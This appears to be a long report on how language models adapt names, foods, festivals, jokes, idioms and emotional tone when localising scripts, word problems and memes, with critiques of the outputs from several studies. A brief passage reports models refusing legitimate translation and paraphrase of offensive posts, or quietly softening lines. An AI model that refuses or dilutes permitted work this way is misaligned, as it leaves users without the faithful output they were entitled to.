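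Suchdev and Lovato found that their three models nearly always changed a name but often chose different replacements, so that Sarah could become Giulia, Sofia or Chiara in Italian. Each model reused names, however, and the names were less varied than in the English problems. Their Shannon entropy, a measure of variety, fell by an average of 2.64 bits, which is roughly what happens when a pool of equally common names shrinks to a sixth of its size.

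Famous names need more care because readers know facts about the people who have them. *MET* tells its model to prefer ordinary names and to keep the facts true if it must use a well-known one. In its example, the adapted text must not turn Faker, a Korean professional gamer, into a singer.

A replacement food has to play the same role in the scene as the original. Llama-2 70B did this well when a character praises Rachel for getting her morning bagel right almost every time. It changed the bagel to chai, which people also want every morning and which offers even more ways to get the order wrong. An example in the study's instructions to Mixtral is much worse. Joey tells Ross that there are as many women as there are flavours of ice cream, and that he should grab a spoon. The adapted speech changes the ice cream to biryani and lists its "flavors" as including butter chicken, paneer tikka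 and paan, which are separate foods rather than flavours of biryani. Kulfi, a frozen dessert with many flavours, would have kept the comparison and the reference to a spoon.

Places suggest a class of person or a kind of outing. When two characters say they come from Brooklyn Heights and Cleveland, Llama-3 70B keeps the contrast by changing these to Bandra, a fashionable part of Mumbai, and Ahmedabad, a big city some way off. In another scene, Franny has returned from Florida, where she pushed her aunt through Parrot Jungle, a tourist attraction. All three models change Florida to Goa. One replaces Parrot Jungle with a flea market and another with a spice plantation, both believable outings with an elderly relative. Llama-3 8B has Franny pushing her aunt "through the beach", which is less believable because it is hard to push someone across sand.

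Models can also adapt a text to the wrong country. Suchdev and Lovato's prompt specified pupils in India for the Bengali translations, but the models gave prices in taka, the currency of Bangladesh, in 77 of 101 cases. In Hindi they used rupees every time. One Bengali version replaced a Western song with "Amar Sonar Bangla", the national anthem of Bangladesh. The models seem to have inferred the country from the language instead of using the one given in the prompt.

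Festivals are tied to a season, to customs and to the people who celebrate them. In the Urdu and Sindhi problems, an Easter egg hunt became an egg-search competition on Eid, although egg hunts aren't an Eid custom. Eid also moves about eleven days earlier each year because the Islamic calendar is lunar, so it won't always suit a story that needs spring weather.

In *Friends*, Joey explains that the only candles in the flat are for Chanukah because Chandler's old roommate was Jewish. The Llama-3 70B version makes the roommate Hindu, the candles diyas (small oil lamps) and the greeting "Happy Diwali". These replacements match the original religion, object and festival, but they lose Joey's reason for mentioning the roommate, which is to explain something unusual in the flat. About four in five people in India are Hindu, so having had a Hindu roommate wouldn't explain anything unusual there.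 A Parsi or Christian roommate, with whatever candles the family uses, would have been a better match.

When replacing a brand, the adapter should check the price, the type of customer and anything else the scene mentions. Wendy's can become Haldiram's, an Indian snack company with restaurants, if the characters only want a cheap meal. Haldiram's does not work in an argument about whether it is better to be the mascot Mr. Peanut or the mascot Mr. Salty. Joey backs Mr. Salty because he is a sailor and must therefore be tough. Llama-3 70B has the friends choose between being Haldiram's and being Bikano, a rival company, so Joey's argument about the sailor is lost and he defends Bikano as "a strong brand" instead.

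A replacement for an institution needs the same function and often the same sort of name. One of the models changed FICA to "Income Tax", which is accurate enough for a payroll deduction but loses Rachel's misunderstanding, because nobody could mistake income tax for a person. "TDS", the abbreviation on Indian pay slips for tax deducted at source, would have kept the misunderstanding possible.

Human translators make compromises here too. *PETra* (2025), a corpus of places where translators spell out what the original readers would have known, includes an example in which the American FDA becomes the "American Ministry of Health". The translation is clearer but somewhat less accurate, because the FDA only regulates food and medicines. When the exact institution doesn't matter, stating what it means for the character is often simpler. Dukmak describes an English translation of a Swedish children's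 book in which a girl's B in geography becomes "very good marks".

### Broken bindis and edible letters

The oddest failures in the *Friends* study involve the physical properties of things. Paul is telling Monica how he got over being left, and suggests accidentally breaking something valuable of the other person's, "say her–". Monica guesses "leg?" He says that is one way, but he went for the watch. In the Llama-2 70B version, Monica guesses "bindi?" instead. A bindi is a decorative mark on the forehead, usually a sticker or powder, so it can't be broken, and it isn't valuable.

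Later Paul is struggling to finish a sentence, and Monica asks if he wants to spell it out with noodles. Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 8B change the noodles to naan, a flatbread. Llama-3 70B, the strongest of the three, changes them to gulab jamun, round sweets in syrup. Monica's question makes sense because noodles bend into letters. Someone could perhaps tear naan into letters, but they couldn't spell out a sentence with gulab jamun.

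Both replacements are Indian, and naan, like noodles, is a food. Singh and colleagues attribute such errors to poor reasoning about cultural objects, which seems right for the choice of replacement. But the earlier mistake was replacing the originals at all. The prompt asked only for changes to what was foreign, offensive or sensitive. Legs are familiar everywhere, and instant noodles are so common in India that Llama-3 8B itself used Maggi to localise a different joke. A model might have counted breaking a leg as offensive, but the noodles met none of the prompt's criteria.

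Mixtral caught these mistakes and explained them sensibly. It marked fewer than 1% of all edits as incorrect. The true share may be higher, because Singh and colleagues warn that ratings of single edits may not account for the whole conversation, and a poor replacement often looks harmless until a later line depends on it.

### A festival added and the DVDs left behind

In the DIWALI study, Sahoo and colleagues found the same weakness in seven open-weight models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. Their dataset lists 8,817 Indian items under 17 headings, including food, festivals, clothing, dance forms and names, and covers every state and union territory. They gathered the items with GPT-4o and web searches, drawing heavily on official tourism and culture sites, and one of them inspected every entry by hand. Such a list is good for checking whether a replacement is Indian, but not whether it fits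 the story.

In one problem the models adapted, Billy sells DVDs to eight customers on a Tuesday. In Llama-3.1-8B's version, Rohan sells CDs on Diwali. Sahoo and colleagues call this surface adaptation because it names the festival but includes nothing that people do at it. Mistral-7B keeps the DVDs and writes "Tuesdays (Til-lakshadhi)", but "Til-lakshadhi" doesn't appear to be the name of any well-known festival. Gemma-2-9B changes only the man's name, to Babu.

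For deep adaptation, Sahoo and colleagues want the activity to fit the event. Their example is Durga Puja, which people in Bengal associate with pandal hopping, or visiting one temporary shrine after another around the neighbourhood. By that standard, Rohan should be selling clay lamps or boxes of sweets, which would leave the arithmetic unchanged.

They also mark Gemma down for leaving Tuesday alone, which seems harsh. Tuesday is not foreign to India, and nothing in the problem calls for a holiday. In Davies's terms, putting Diwali there is creation, and it required a festive scene that the model didn't write. Changing only Billy to Babu may be the best of the three answers, even if the problem stays dull and DVDs are out of date in both countries.

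Another problem does contain a foreign item, fruit roll-ups, a flat fruit snack that comes rolled up. Marcell and Beatrice hold a contest to see who can eat the most, "so they unroll as many as they can find". Hers end up two roll-ups wide and 24 long, and his are three wide and 14 long. The replacement therefore has to unroll into a strip that the children can lay side by side and end to end. Llama-3.1-8B chose jam-filled parathas, which are flat and might come rolled. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B chose sweets that can't be unrolled. Gemma-2-9B had the children unwrap laddoos, which are balls, and Mistral-7B had them unroll jalebis, which are brittle spirals of fried batter.

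Mistral also changed the arithmetic. In the original, Beatrice has 2 × 24 = 48 roll-ups and Marcell has 3 × 14 = 42, for an average of 45. Mistral's version makes Meera's stack of jalebis "twice as wide" instead of two wide. If that means twice the width of Ramesh's stack, which is three wide, she has 6 × 24 = 144 and the average is 93. The model probably failed to preserve the number when it adapted the description of the stack to jalebis.

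Sahoo and colleagues say that their analysis of surface and deep adaptation rests on a few examples. The models were also small and dated from 2023 and 2024, and larger current models may well avoid mistakes like the unrolled jalebis. But the much stronger mid-2025 models that moved an egg hunt to Eid made the same sort of mistake as the model that had CDs being sold on Diwali.

### A short dialogue, item by item

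The following invented scene has six lines and six culture-specific items. The task is to move it to India for a television audience and keep it funny. The couple, Maya and Jay, can keep their names, which would pass in either country. The last column shows whether each replacement would appear on a standard list of Indian items with headings like those in the DIWALI dataset. Those headings include festivals, clothing, places and food, but not shops.

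| Speaker | American version | Indian version | On a standard list? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maya | My parents want us there for Thanksgiving. | My parents want us there for Diwali. | Yes |
| Jay | I'll wear my tuxedo. | I'll wear my sherwani. | Yes |
| Maya | It's only dinner in Cleveland. | It's only dinner in Nagpur. | Yes |
| Jay | Then I'll bring a pizza. | Then I'll bring a pizza. | Not replaced |
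| Maya | Last year you brought a fruitcake, and Dad used it as a doorstop. | Last year you brought soan papdi, and Dad used it as a doorstop. | Yes |
| Jay | Fine. I'll get him a real doorstop from Walmart. | Fine. I'll get him a real doorstop from DMart. | No |

Diwali works as a replacement for Thanksgiving because it also falls in autumn and brings grown-up children home. Nobody in the text mentions a turkey or giving thanks, so nothing else has to change.

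Jay has to be overdressed at the family Diwali so that Maya has something to correct. A sherwani is a long formal coat that men wear mostly at weddings, so it suits the scene. A kurta, a loose shirt, would be the wrong choice because many guests would wear one.

Nagpur, like Cleveland, is a large inland city that few people think of as glamorous. Mumbai would spoil the word "only".

The pizza can stay, since it is a level 1 item. Jay has gone from too much effort to hardly any, and an Indian audience will see that without help.

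Soan papdi shares fruitcake's reputation as an unwanted gift, but it wouldn't work in Maya's line, which depends on fruitcake being heavy and hard enough to hold a door open. Indians joke that boxes of soan papdi pass from house to house at Diwali because nobody wants to keep them, much as Americans joke about fruitcake at Christmas. However, the sweet is made of fine, flaky threads that crumble when you pick them up.

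DMart, an Indian discount chain, matches Walmart on price, so Jay is still spending as little as he can on Maya's father. An expensive department store would have hidden that. The list omits only this replacement, which is fine, but includes the soan papdi, which ruins the best line in the scene.

The repair is to keep the sweet and change what happens to it. Maya could say, "Last year you brought soan papdi, and by the weekend my aunt had given it back to us." This uses the existing Indian joke about regifting soan papdi, but Jay's reply about a real doorstop no longer follows from it. His line has to change as well, perhaps to "Fine. I'll get him something from DMart that he can't give away." Davies recommended treating the items in a text as a network because of this sort of dependency.

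## Keeping the humour, the idiom and the emotional tone

An adapter can look up whether Indian readers know a sweet or a festival, or ask someone. Tone is harder to check because it doesn't belong to any single word. For example, few Indians ski, so a model replacing foreign items might change the skier to a cricketer in the joke "A skier retired because he was going downhill." Every word of the new sentence would suit India, but the pun would be lost because a cricketer goes downhill only in the figurative sense.

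Replacing a word in a joke can remove what makes it funny. The skier joke uses wordplay, a phrase with two meanings. Other jokes depend on incongruity, where two things don't belong together, or on a reference that the audience shares with the speaker. Some are funny because somebody says something taboo, and a politer word removes the taboo. Many sitcom lines use more than one of these mechanisms.

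The General Theory of Verbal Humor, which the linguists Salvatore Attardo and Victor Raskin proposed in 1991, gives a more precise account. Its central idea is "script opposition", meaning that the text of a joke fits two incompatible ways of understanding the same situation. *Pun Intended* (Taylor, Herbert and Sana, 2026) cites the linguist Veisbergs, who argues that humour can often survive a change of mechanism as long as the opposition stays. In the skier joke, the opposition is between a man on a slope and a man in decline, so a translation could drop the skis if it kept that opposition.

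### Working on one joke at a time

A sensible first step is for the adapter to state the joke's mechanism in a sentence, such as "'Going downhill' means both moving down a slope and getting worse." An adapter who can't write that sentence probably hasn't understood the joke. Next, the adapter names the feeling the text produces and how strong it is, since text that makes readers groan needs a different replacement from text that makes them gasp. Finally, the adapter looks for something in the target culture that produces the same feeling, preferably by the same mechanism.

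An adapted joke needs checking for timing, because the surprise usually has to come at the end of the line. It also needs checking for who the joke is about, because a careless replacement can turn a joke about a foolish character into one about a region, a caste or a religion.

### Puns

The skier joke should get a mild groan and make fun of nobody but the skier. An Indian version needs someone else who goes downhill for a living, such as a driver on the mountain railway at Darjeeling: "The driver of the Darjeeling toy train retired because he was going downhill." This keeps the double meaning and leaves it at the end. Keeping the skier would also work, since many Indian readers know what skiing is even if they have never tried it.

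This repair is easy because both versions are in English. When the language changes too, the double meaning often disappears. But *Puns Lost in Translation* (Ermakova, Kuzmin and Kamps, 2026) gives a French version in which the skier retires because he can't "remonter la pente", which means both to climb back up the slope and to recover from a bad patch. The skier now fails to go up instead of going down, but the opposition is the same.

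They also list ten French versions of "Old photographers never die, they just lose their focus." In one, the photographers become "vieux flous" (old and blurry), one letter away from "vieux fous" (old fools). In another, they catch "pellicules", which means both rolls of film and dandruff. Both puns are good, but a little ruder to photographers than the English. The extra rudeness hardly matters in a one-liner, but it could matter in a speech at a photographer's retirement party.

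Machines have become much better at translating puns into French. On the 307 puns that Ermakova and colleagues used to compare systems, translations from 2023 succeeded 36% of the time and those from the best 2025 system about 77%, where success means keeping the meaning and containing wordplay. On a different set of puns, human annotators accepted only about 17% of the 13,755 translations that systems produced in 2023. Those systems translated literally, which works only when French happens to have the same double meaning.

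Taylor and colleagues built the 2025 system, which resembles the procedure above. Gemini 2.5 Pro finds the pun and its two meanings, and o4-mini translates lists of synonyms for each meaning into French. A search then looks for French words close in meaning to one list and in sound to the other. A language model uses these candidates to write a French pun. Several evaluator prompts then score the pun and send it back for revision up to five times.

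In one example, Tom says "That makes 144" and says it "grossly" (a gross is twelve dozen). In the French version, he says "twelve squared" and says it "carrément", which means "bluntly" but comes from the word for "square". The translation keeps the number and the style of joke, but not the English pun word.

A French speaker trained in translating wordplay judged 42 of the results. The full system succeeded on 37 and a version without revision on 36. A simpler system, which asked for a French pun and rejected attempts that contained no wordplay, succeeded on 20. So most of the improvement seems to have come from working out the two meanings and supplying candidate words, and very little from revision.

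### Jokes that need a shared reference

*TransMeme* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an American meme about celebrating an eighteenth birthday at a bar. It is funny if the audience knows that Americans can't legally drink until 21 and realises that the teenager is already a regular. The audience feels mild, guilty amusement. The joke is on the teenager and, to a lesser extent, on the bar that has been serving him.

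Some Indian readers would miss the joke if it were set in a bar in India, because the drinking age there varies by state. An Indian version needs a rule about turning eighteen that almost everyone knows, such as the minimum age for a driving licence. A boy tells the attendant at a petrol pump that he turned eighteen today, and the attendant replies, "Congratulations. The usual?" As in the original, the last line reveals that he has been breaking the law for some time and that the person serving him went along with it.

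A weaker adaptation would show the boy celebrating with his first legal drive. It keeps the birthday and the licence, but nobody has broken a rule, so there is nothing to find out. The petrol-pump version also removes the alcohol, which might help with a family channel, and the joke still works because it doesn't depend on drink.

### Idioms and proverbs

For an ordinary idiom, the adapter can use a local idiom with the same meaning or state the meaning plainly. The best choice depends on whether the audience was supposed to notice the phrase. The American "getting on my nerves" can become "eating my head" in Indian English, because neither phrase stands out to its audience. If a phrase is odd on purpose, its replacement needs to be equally odd.

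The Friends study includes one of these. Monica has just spent the night with Paul and learns that her colleague Franny slept with him before she did. Franny takes credit for him, saying that before her there was "no snap in his turtle for two years." Most American viewers had probably never heard the expression, but they could work out from the conversation that it was about sex. Singh and colleagues print three adaptations of the scene.

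| | Original | Llama-2 70B | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What Franny guesses about Monica | "You had sex" | "You had sex" | "You got married" | "You had a romantic getaway" |
| Who the man is | Paul the Wine Guy | Rohan the Yoga Guy | Rohan the IT guy | Rohan the Cafe Owner |
| What he lacked for two years | "Snap in his turtle" | "Spark in his chakra" | "Spark in his eyes" | "Spark in his life" |

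The joke relies on a ridiculous euphemism for a taboo subject. A spark in the eyes or in someone's life is a cliché that has little to do with sex. The chakra is closer because it is at least absurd and vaguely bodily, though giving it to a yoga enthusiast makes the joke partly about yoga. Franny might instead say, "Before me, that man had a two-year power cut." Indian viewers are familiar with power cuts, and the innuendo is about as broad as the original.

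An adaptation has to keep the two years, because Paul told Monica earlier in the episode that he hadn't been able to have sex for that long, and Franny's remark reveals that he uses the same story on other women. All three models kept this detail, but an adapter who saw only the one line would have no reason to keep it.

Models that translate line by line are prone to taking figurative language literally. *Enhancing Entertainment Translation for Indian Languages Using Adaptive Context, Style and LLMs* (Singh, Zaki and Wasnik, 2025) gives an example in which ChatGPT took "fruits", meaning a reward, literally. The paper's method, developed at Sony Research India, divides a film script into serious, casual and neutral sections. For each line, it gives the model summaries of relevant scenes and a description of how the characters have been talking, including their idioms. In comparisons, the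 resulting translations did better than the same models' unaided translations more often than not.

Models can also make up proverbs. *FFE-Hallu* (2026) tests six models for this in Persian by having them supply an idiom that fits a given meaning, give the established Persian equivalent of an English idiom, and judge whether a fabricated expression is genuine. An Indian adaptation carries the same risk, since a model can easily invent an "old Indian saying", though a native speaker can usually spot one in seconds.

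### When the model makes a line politer

In the scene with Franny, softening the language changed the story as well as the tone. Franny has just come back from a holiday, sees Monica and guesses that she has had sex. Llama-2 70B kept the guess, but Llama-3 8B turned one night with a man Monica hardly knows into a wedding that her friend missed. When Franny then implies that she knows Rohan in the same way as Monica does, she appears to be saying that she used to be married to him.

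The marriage also spoils the joke. Franny's guess is impressive because Monica shows no obvious sign of what she has done. Many Indian brides wear visible signs of marriage, such as a mangalsutra (a necklace), so Franny could easily tell that Monica had married. Monica also changes from a woman whose friend has caught her out to a newlywed accepting congratulations. The "romantic getaway" in the Llama-3 70B version does less damage, but it gives the trip to Monica when Franny is the one who has been away.

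The prompt partly explains these changes. Singh and colleagues told the models to adapt taboo content and keep the humour just as strong, two aims that conflict in Franny's line. The prompt also included sample dialogues with cautious adaptations. In one, "Hope I score tonight!" became "Hope it goes well!" and a kiss became a handshake.

Softening a line is sometimes right. A broadcaster may forbid the original wording, or the new audience may include children. Softening can also be more faithful to the original. American viewers might barely notice the words "had sex", while an Indian family watching together might find them excruciating. A literal translation would then have a stronger effect in India than the original had in America, and a milder one would come closer to the equal effect that Nida wanted.

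But the softer line must not change the facts of the story. Franny could say, "Somebody stayed over, didn't they?" Adults will understand her, her next question ("So? Who?") still follows, and Monica can still discover that Paul has lied to her. When Franny complains that she was pushing her aunt around a tourist attraction while Monica was having sex, she could say instead that Monica was "having overnight guests". This may be slightly funnier, because Franny is now being sarcastic.

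Asking a model to keep strong language doesn't always work. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), a study of translating social media posts, Llama-3.1-8B refused to translate some posts that it treated as offensive. It refused more often when given detailed guidelines, up to 8% of the time on two datasets, probably because the guidelines told it to preserve profanity. In *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), GPT-4o-mini occasionally refused to paraphrase extremely offensive sentences. Refusals are easy to notice, but a softened line can read well, so someone has to compare it with the original to detect the change.

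### Memes between China and the United States

Memes leave very little room to explain a joke because their captions are short. *Beyond Translation* (Zhao, Zhang and Ignat, 2026) adapted 6,315 memes between Chinese and American audiences, about half in each direction. LLaVA 1.6 13B, an open model that reads images and text, analysed the humour and references in each meme and wrote a new caption. An image generator then made a new picture. Three bilingual raters who knew both cultures scored 628 of the adapted memes on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives their scores.

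| What they rated | Chinese to US | US to Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caption quality | 4.78, 4.35, 3.46 | 4.82, 4.41, 3.52 |
| Preservation of intent | 4.24, 4.00, 3.29 | 3.89, 3.67, 2.93 |
| Overall | 4.55, 4.21, 3.45 | 4.28, 3.96, 3.17 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that American memes adapted for Chinese readers came out clearly better than Chinese memes adapted for Americans, with an average score of 4.48 against 3.93. But in the individual scores they publish, all three raters gave the Chinese memes adapted for Americans higher marks overall and for intent. Caption scores were almost the same in both directions. It is unclear which figures are wrong, so the study doesn't show which direction is harder.

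Some adaptations got the tone wrong because the caption was too formal for a meme or the new format couldn't hold the structure of the joke. The Chinese word "neijuan", often translated as "involution", describes people competing ever harder for rewards that don't grow. The pipeline's American caption, "The grind never stops", keeps the exhaustion but drops the futile competition. An American could post it as a boast, while the original was a complaint about a system.

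The test also included little bitter or satirical humour. Joy was the main emotion in about 70% of the source memes, and Zhao and colleagues warn that their scores for intent may therefore be too optimistic.

TransMeme divides the work among several models. One works out the joke, and another decides whether to keep, rephrase or replace each reference. A third, trained on human-ranked slang translations, writes the caption, and a critic checks the result and can send it back. Five bilingual annotators compared the output on 200 memes. Zheng and colleagues report an average of 4.12 out of 5, against 3.10 for a system that planned everything with one detailed prompt and 1.81 for the method of Zhao and colleagues. That method had averaged about 3.9 in its original study, which used different raters, so scores from different meme studies aren't comparable.

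The staged method improved wording more than meaning. Compared with the single detailed prompt, it raised the expression score from 2.48 to 4.33 but the intent score only from 3.39 to 3.95. Training on people's rankings seems to matter a lot. When Zheng and colleagues removed it, the captions' average humour score from a model judge fell from 4.06 to 2.63. Qwen3-Max, a much larger model without this training, scored 3.76 in the same role.

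Only 181 of 1,000 memes, 155 of them Chinese, involved explicit planning of the references. Another model, acting as judge, preferred the planned version in 180 of those cases. One meme used a Chinese euphemism for menstruation that literally mentions an aunt, and without some planning an English reader might have thought it meant an actual relative.

The critic sent back 125 memes, and revision improved 105 of them according to the judge. The critic was good at catching wrong references and changed meanings, but it sent back only one meme for weak humour or awkward wording. Yet when Zheng and colleagues examined the 400 memes on which TransMeme did not rank first, they blamed weak humour for 271 and gaps in cultural knowledge for just 21. For now, a person from the target audience probably needs to check whether the jokes are still funny.

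### Translating the analysis instead of the joke

In *Psychology-Driven Enhancement of Humour Translation*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prompt a model to break a joke into its topic, its angle (the direction it takes) and its punchline. The model translates this analysis, then writes a new joke from the translated analysis alone. The three parts come from a theory of monologue jokes, in which the topic is a news item, so the method suits one-liners better than banter between friends.

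The main test used 500 short English jokes and translated them into Chinese. A GPT-4-based metric scored the humour from 0 to 100.

| Model | Ordinary translation | Best rival method | Analysis first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.0 | 57.7 | 61.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.8 | 58.0 | 63.8 |
| Yi-Large | 53.4 | 58.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 53.2 | 59.3 | 70.5 |

The approach beat the best rival method by an average of 7.75 points, but it needs a model that can analyse a joke. Qwen2.5-14B gained about ten points over the rival method, while Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model in the study, lost eleven.

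These results are encouraging, but Su and colleagues scored humour, fluency and coherence, and none of these measures whether the Chinese joke is still the same joke. A model that writes from an analysis can invent a different, funnier one. This may not matter for a page of unconnected jokes, but in a sitcom the next character has to reply to the line, so Indian viewers would soon notice if the new joke didn't fit the reply.

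### Whether strong feeling survives

There is less evidence about emotions other than amusement, and most of it comes from translation. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (Castaldo, Monti and Castilho, 2026) compares Italian translations of an excerpt from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*. The study used a dictionary of emotional words to find the most intense sentences in a published human translation, then checked whether versions by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral came close to the same intensity.

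The models preserved between 38% and 46% of these emotional peaks. After professional translators edited the output, the figure rose to 62% for GPT-3.5 and 54% for GPT-4, but fell to 31% for Mistral. Castaldo and colleagues suggest that editors of a poor draft put their effort into fixing errors and have little left for conveying emotion.

These percentages should be read with caution. The study describes 20 peaks, but the printed counts of preserved peaks (five or six for the unedited versions) match the percentages only if there were 13. Either way, the models missed more than half, and they differed from each other by one or two sentences. Nobody asked Italian readers whether they felt the difference.

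In a larger test for *Beyond Semantics*, Wiśniewski and Czudy (2026) had three small models translate 7,386 Reddit comments from English into five European languages and back. Classifiers trained to recognise 22 emotions then labelled the results. Their F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, fell by only 2.9 to 4.9 points on average. EuroLLM 9B lost the least, followed by Aya Expanse 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The loss was milder than in the Atwood excerpt, but the classifiers only had to identify which emotion was present, so a furious comment that came back merely annoyed could still count as anger.

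Wiśniewski and Czudy also tried asking the models to preserve "the emotions, tone, and intensity" of the original. This changed the wording of 27.5% to 71% of the comments, depending on the model and language, but hardly affected how much emotion was preserved. EuroLLM preserved very slightly more, and the other two models slightly less. They used the same request for every comment and did not test telling a model which feeling each comment expressed and how strongly, which an adapter who has worked through a scene line by line could do.

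## Instructing the model and revising what it writes

The Friends study gave the model the same prompt with every dialogue. Singh and colleagues chose this prompt after trying a few versions on a small scale and didn't measure what each part contributed, so it is best read as a reasonable first draft.

### The *Friends* prompt in parts

The table sorts the instructions by function and adds what each leaves the model to decide.

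| Function | What the prompt asks for | What the model has to work out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What to change | References foreign to India, very foreign humour and slang, offensive or taboo content | Which items in this dialogue qualify |
| What to keep | Characters' names, coherence and the original intent | What this scene is trying to do |
| Emotional intensity | Humour and other emotions as strong as before | Which line carries the joke |
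| Format | English only, one line for each original line, the same speakers | What to do when a joke needs more room |
| Worked examples | Two short dialogues with finished adaptations | How closely to imitate them |

The first gap is the easiest to close. The annotators had already marked the culture-specific items in these scripts, but the prompt didn't include the marks, which suited an experiment on whether models can find such items themselves. Someone adapting a real script would do better to list the items in the prompt and note which ones to keep.

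The request about emotional intensity is one clause in the same sentence as the request to adapt taboo content. Wiśniewski and Czudy's tests on Reddit comments suggest that such a general request does little. For the scene in which Franny guesses what Monica has been doing, the adapter could instead write, "Franny must guess correctly that a man stayed the night, and the two years must stay in." Even if this doesn't improve the model's output, a reviser can check the scene for both points.

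### What the worked examples teach

Models imitate examples as well as following instructions, and these two examples conflict with the rest of the prompt. In the first, Mary asks whether her skirt is right for a date, and Angela tells her to wear a gown instead. In the adaptation, Mary asks about a kurta, and Angela tells her to wear a kurta instead. The instructions didn't call for changing the skirt, because skirts aren't foreign to India.

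In the second example, Emily has tried a new Italian restaurant because of the crowd at the vegan cafe in the arts district. In the Indian version, the restaurant serves food from Kerala and the crowd is at a "chai stall near the temple". Large Indian cities have vegan cafes and arts districts, and Emily, whose friend is applying for an editor's job, is the sort of person who might go to them. The example places her in an older and more religious India, and a model that imitates it will probably do the same to other characters. The change also makes her choice odd, because a chai stall sells tea and snacks and is not a usual alternative to a restaurant.

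Both examples replace almost everything an adapter could replace. This may be one reason Llama-3 8B changed so much that wasn't foreign, but the study didn't include a run without the examples for comparison. *Agentic AI Translate* (Yamada, 2026) cites earlier research in which a single badly matched example could make a translation worse than having no examples would. A safer set would include one dialogue in which a foreign item stays and another in which nothing needs to change.

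### Instructions that the models ignored

In the scene with Franny, Llama-3 8B renamed both speakers, Monica and Franny, although the prompt banned this. Franny became Riya. The model also changed "my Aunt Roz" to "my Chachi", using a Hindi word for aunt, although the prompt ruled out mixing languages. The two larger models kept the speakers' names, but all three models changed Paul to Rohan. Paul doesn't speak, so the models may have treated his name as another foreign reference.

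A short program can catch mistakes like these by comparing the speakers' names with the original, counting the lines and searching for any name on a protected list. It can't check whether the adaptation preserves the original's intent, so human readers should spend their time on that.

### A test with more than one instruction

The *Friends* study used the same prompt for every dialogue, so it can't show what a different instruction would have done. CanMT allows that comparison, although it tests translation between languages and not adaptation within English. Yuan and colleagues took their sentences from novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, *Anna Karenina* and Yasunari Kawabata's *The Old Capital*. Two language models picked out culture-specific items, a third filtered the list, and people removed sentences that didn't match their translations, which left 1,470 sentences. Eight of the 12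 translation directions run between Chinese and English, Spanish, Japanese or Russian, and the other four link English with Spanish and Japanese.

The model judge was also given the professional translation. The overall score is the unweighted average of the judge's ratings on five criteria, each out of 7.

| Criterion | What the judge considers | The question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contextual accuracy | The culture-specific item | Does it mean what the author meant here? |
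| Cultural adaptation | The culture-specific item | Will the new readers understand it without confusion or offence? |
| Functional equivalence | The whole sentence | Does it inform, criticise or move readers as the original did? |
| Fidelity | The whole sentence | Has the literal content survived? |
| Naturalness | The whole sentence | Does it read like something a native speaker wrote? |

CanMT's scoring guide for contextual accuracy reserves the top marks for the accepted translation of an item, where one exists, and deducts a point for an otherwise accurate alternative. CanMT therefore rewards finding the established equivalent, but it barely measures the ability to invent something new, such as a good replacement joke in a sitcom.

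Average scores ranged from 3.10 for NLLB-200, a specialised translation model, to 5.18 for Grok-4.1. GPT-4 scored 5.14, DeepSeek-V3.2 5.08 and Google Translate 4.50. Larger models scored higher within a family, with Qwen2.5 rising from 4.10 at 7 billion parameters to 4.91 at 72 billion. The order at the top is less certain, because DeepSeek-V3.2 came first when Yuan and colleagues reran the models available through an online interface with random variation set to zero.

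Place names and natural features were the easiest items, averaging 5.03 for contextual accuracy. Organisations averaged 4.88, material objects 4.64 and social customs 4.58. Idioms, allusions and other figurative language scored lowest, at 4.39. In one failure, a Chinese narrator recalls that his father called him hopeless with an idiom that literally means "beyond the help of medicine". The translation reads, "I was raised without medicine, my mother said."

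Running the model again often doesn't help. Yuan and colleagues took the worst cases from five strong models and generated two more translations of each sentence. Between 42% and 51% of these cases scored 3 or lower for contextual accuracy on all three attempts.

### Asking for a freer translation

By default, the models tended toward semantic translation, and this held across several randomness settings. The communicative prompt, which allowed rewording but no omissions, affected two strong models quite differently.

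| Model | Naturalness | Functional equivalence | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 4.61 to 4.94 | 4.90 to 5.07 | 5.10 to 4.94 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.80 to 4.71 | 5.07 to 4.95 | 5.07 to 4.72 |

GPT-4o's translations gained 0.33 points in naturalness and lost 0.16 in fidelity, which was the expected trade-off. DeepSeek-V3.2's overall scores fell on both measures, but nearly all of the drop in naturalness came from Chinese-to-Russian translation, where the score fell from 4.69 to 3.69. Across the other 11 directions, naturalness hardly changed on average, while fidelity still fell by almost 0.3. The prompt made DeepSeek's translations from Spanish into English clearly more natural.

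The comparison is flawed because the communicative prompt calls the model an "award-winning literary translator", while the default prompt calls it a "professional translation expert". Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the more flattering description. An adapter should test such an instruction on a few pages in the target language before using it on a whole series.

### Letting the model reason first

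Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer. In CanMT, doing so raised the overall scores of four Qwen3 models and the specialised translator Seed-X by 0.09 to 0.18 points. These gains are small compared with the 0.41 points added by moving from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to the 8-billion one without reasoning.

*On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026), which uses the 18th-century Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, found no systematic advantage for reasoning models. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, scored highest of the models at 3.89, followed by Gemini-2.5-Flash (3.87) and DeepSeek-V3 (3.83), which the study classes as non-reasoning. Human translations scored 4.27. This result is compatible with CanMT's, since CanMT compares the same model with and without reasoning, while this study compares different models.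 Reasoning probably helps a given model a little, but the choice of model matters more.

Models handled the novel's references to objects and nature relatively well but struggled with its etiquette and honorifics, where the right wording depends on who is speaking to whom. Someone adapting the text can explain some of these relationships in the prompt, for instance that one character is the other's boss and resents it.

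### Knowing the right word and not using it

Some poor translations come from a lack of knowledge, but models also mistranslate items when they seem to have the knowledge they need. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o write four-option multiple-choice questions asking for the best translation of each item in its sentence. Models translated better on sentences where they answered every question correctly. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, averaged 5.11 for contextual accuracy on those sentences and 4.52 on the rest.

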